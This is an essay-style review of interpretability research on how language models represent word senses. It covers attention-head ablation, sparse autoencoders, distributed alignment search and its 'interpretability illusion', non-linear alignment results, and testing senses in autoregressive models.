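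The two heads differed when the clue was moved. In "friendly sort of lamb", one still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mainly to "of", so the second is better described as attending to the previous word. Pythia-410M had several heads that attended to the clue in both positions, and some that attended to it whether it was a noun or a verb.

Rivière and Trott then zeroed the weights that control these heads' attention. Strictly, this edits weights, but it involves no training and only stops the heads from choosing positions by their content. In the intact Pythia-14M, the cosines explained 0.15 of the variance in human relatedness ratings. Disabling these heads lowered that share by about 0.03 more than disabling other heads in the same layer. In Pythia-410M, the extra loss averaged only 0.001 across layers, and there was none at the last layer, which was the best. Other heads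 may do the same job. The experiment measured only similarity scores in both models, so it shows that certain heads help to separate the senses, but not that the model's predictions depend on the separation.

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied layers without changing the activations. They used sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations into simpler features, and checked whether a word's most active feature was the same in both sentences of 1,112 pairs. In GPT-2 small, pairs with different meanings had different top features more often from about layer 6 onwards. In layer 4, the same measure was higher for the attention output than for other parts of the layer.

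Neither result is strong evidence about where senses become distinct. An autoencoder that activates features at random scores best on this measure, because it gives different features to every pair, even pairs with the same meaning. In layer 4, the attention features did worse on a score that also includes same-meaning pairs. The autoencoders also reconstructed deeper layers less accurately, which could make their top features less consistent.

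Ait Hou and Hwa found that many autoencoder features don't separate senses at all. Depending on the layer and model, 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses, and an autoencoder with four times as many features did no better. They also compared the effects of sharing a word and sharing a meaning, using

(same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

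where each term is an average similarity. In GPT-2, this ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. It stays positive, so even in the last layer "bank" the lender resembles "bank" the riverside more than either resembles its own synonyms.

The results suggest that context begins to separate senses in early layers and that the word's form matters less in later ones. They don't show at which layer the model uses a sense. Ait Hou and Hwa's main ablation covers all layers at once, and Cruz and Aji change only the final state. Scott and colleagues compare layers, but they swap whole vectors, which also carry topic and grammar. A better experiment would change only the sense, one layer at a time, and measure the effect on words such as "triangle" and "fountain".

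### Searching for the direction that encodes a sense

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is one way to find what to change. It looks for a direction in a model's vectors and patches only the part of the vector along that direction. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, write the intervention as

new vector = b + (s · a − b · a) a

where b is the vector from the sentence being changed, s is the vector from the other sentence, and a is a direction of length 1. For b = (−3, 1), s = (3, −1) and a = (1, 0), the result is (3, 1), which changes the sense and keeps the tense. DAS finds a by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen, by making the output match the other sentence as often as possible.

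The DAS search can create the effect it is meant to detect. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first encodes the word's sense but does not affect the model's prediction. The second is always 0 in ordinary sentences, but the model would predict "triangle" if it were positive. The town vector is (−3, 0) and the shape vector is (3, 0). DAS can choose the direction a = (1, 1)/√2, which points equally along both numbers. Replacing the town vector's component along a with the shape vector's gives (0, 3), so the model predicts "triangle" even though it does not use the sense in ordinary sentences. Patching the whole vector gives (3, 0), which leaves the prediction unchanged.

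*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It splits a direction that DAS found in a real model into causally disconnected and causally relevant parts, and compares patching each part with patching the whole component. The illusion also occurred with 100-dimensional subspaces.

Random networks provide another warning. As Arora and colleagues note, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) found that DAS could produce substantial causal effects in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Arora and colleagues therefore added a control in which each method had to make the model produce arbitrary outputs. They tested nine Pythia models on 29 tasks, nearly all about grammar. The table compares DAS with a linear probe and with the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. The effects are changes in log odds:

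| Model | DAS | Probe | Difference in means | DAS, adjusted | Probe, adjusted | Difference in means, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

Before the adjustment, DAS has by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the probe beats DAS in the six largest models, and even the difference in means beats DAS in Pythia-6.9B. Much of DAS's apparent strength therefore comes from its ability to impose almost any behaviour on a model.

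Restricting DAS to straight directions at least limits what it can find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, a researcher can align any network with any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each input gives a different internal state and that every output is reachable from each layer. An arbitrarily complicated map can then identify the input from the state, compute what the algorithm would output, and select a state that produces that output, so the network doesn't have to carry out the algorithm itself.

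Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that training can find such maps. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Using a flexible non-linear map, they matched a hypothesised algorithm to untrained Pythia models with 100% accuracy. In an equivalent result for word senses, an untrained model would appear to choose a sense of "square" and then a continuation that fits it.

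Defenders have several replies. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the charge of illusion. *Interpretability at Scale* reports that the structure it found in Alpaca, a language model, still held when the inputs and instructions changed. Sutter and colleagues' own results support testing on changed inputs, since their flexible map failed on names it had not seen in training. Linear maps also came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

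I find the generalisation test the most useful of these replies. For "square", we would learn a direction from some contexts, test it on others with different vocabulary, and include an untrained control. A direction that passed could still encode topic rather than sense, so the test sentences would also need to vary the two independently.

### Which objections apply to simple ablation

Ablating neurons avoids the main objections to DAS because it trains nothing. Sutter and colleagues' theorem depends on a flexible map, which Ait Hou and Hwa didn't use. They chose neurons by how the activations differed between senses, without looking at the effect on the output, so the choice wasn't tuned to produce a result. Setting neurons to their averages also wouldn't trigger the illusion in the example, because the number that is always 0 would stay at 0. Ablating along a direction found by DAS is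 riskier because it can trigger the illusion. In the same example, it would turn (−3, 0) into (−1.5, 1.5) and again make the model predict "triangle".

An untrained network would still be a useful control, because it also has neurons that respond differently to different contexts, and ablating them changes its output somewhat. Ablation can also put a network into combinations of activations that ordinary text never produces. Ablating randomly chosen neurons controls for this only partly, since selective neurons may be more active or have larger outgoing weights.

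Cruz and Aji's most successful method of choosing components is more like DAS, because they pick each component by its effect on the same words they then use to measure success.

Ablation is simple, but it can miss a sense that is spread across many neurons. Rozner and Shain describe a similar dilemma for DAS, which can find structure in untrained models yet miss structure that isn't linear. They propose perturbation as a way to avoid this dilemma, since it assumes nothing about how the model encodes a sense. They acknowledge that perturbation doesn't reveal that encoding or how to change it, but suggest that it could be a first step towards finding mechanisms to steer.

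### Senses in autoregressive models

Rozner and Shain tested senses only in masked models because the context that shows a word's sense often comes after the word. Training an autoregressive model to replace "duck" with "glam" in "A duck quacks" would only teach it to predict "glam" after "A", whatever sense of "duck" was meant. Rozner and Shain note that DAS would have the same problem.

They suggest adapting echo embeddings, a technique that gives the model the text twice so that it has read the whole sentence before it reaches the word again. But a model that has just read "A duck quacks" can predict the second "duck" by copying the first, so perturbation might only teach it to stop copying. Replacing the first "duck" with a placeholder would avoid this.

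A simpler option is to run perturbation on sentences in which the clue comes first, such as the 504 pairs that Rivière and Trott took from RAW-C. Rozner and Shain's syntax experiment shows that the method works on an autoregressive model.

Activation interventions suit autoregressive models better because researchers can leave the ambiguous word visible and measure the predictions that follow it. Ait Hou and Hwa ablated neurons in GPT-2 and in larger autoregressive models with up to 13 billion parameters. Cruz and Aji repeated their experiment on Pythia-410M and OPT-350M, where choosing components by the model's own top predictions succeeded in 81% and 85% of cases, respectively. All of these models are much smaller than today's leading systems.

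Sentences in which the clue comes after the ambiguous word are still difficult to test. In "The bank was muddy", the sense becomes clear only at "muddy", so an experimenter would have to intervene there or later. Ait Hou and Hwa changed activations only at the ambiguous word, so their results provide little evidence about such sentences. Including these sentences probably also made the measured effects smaller.
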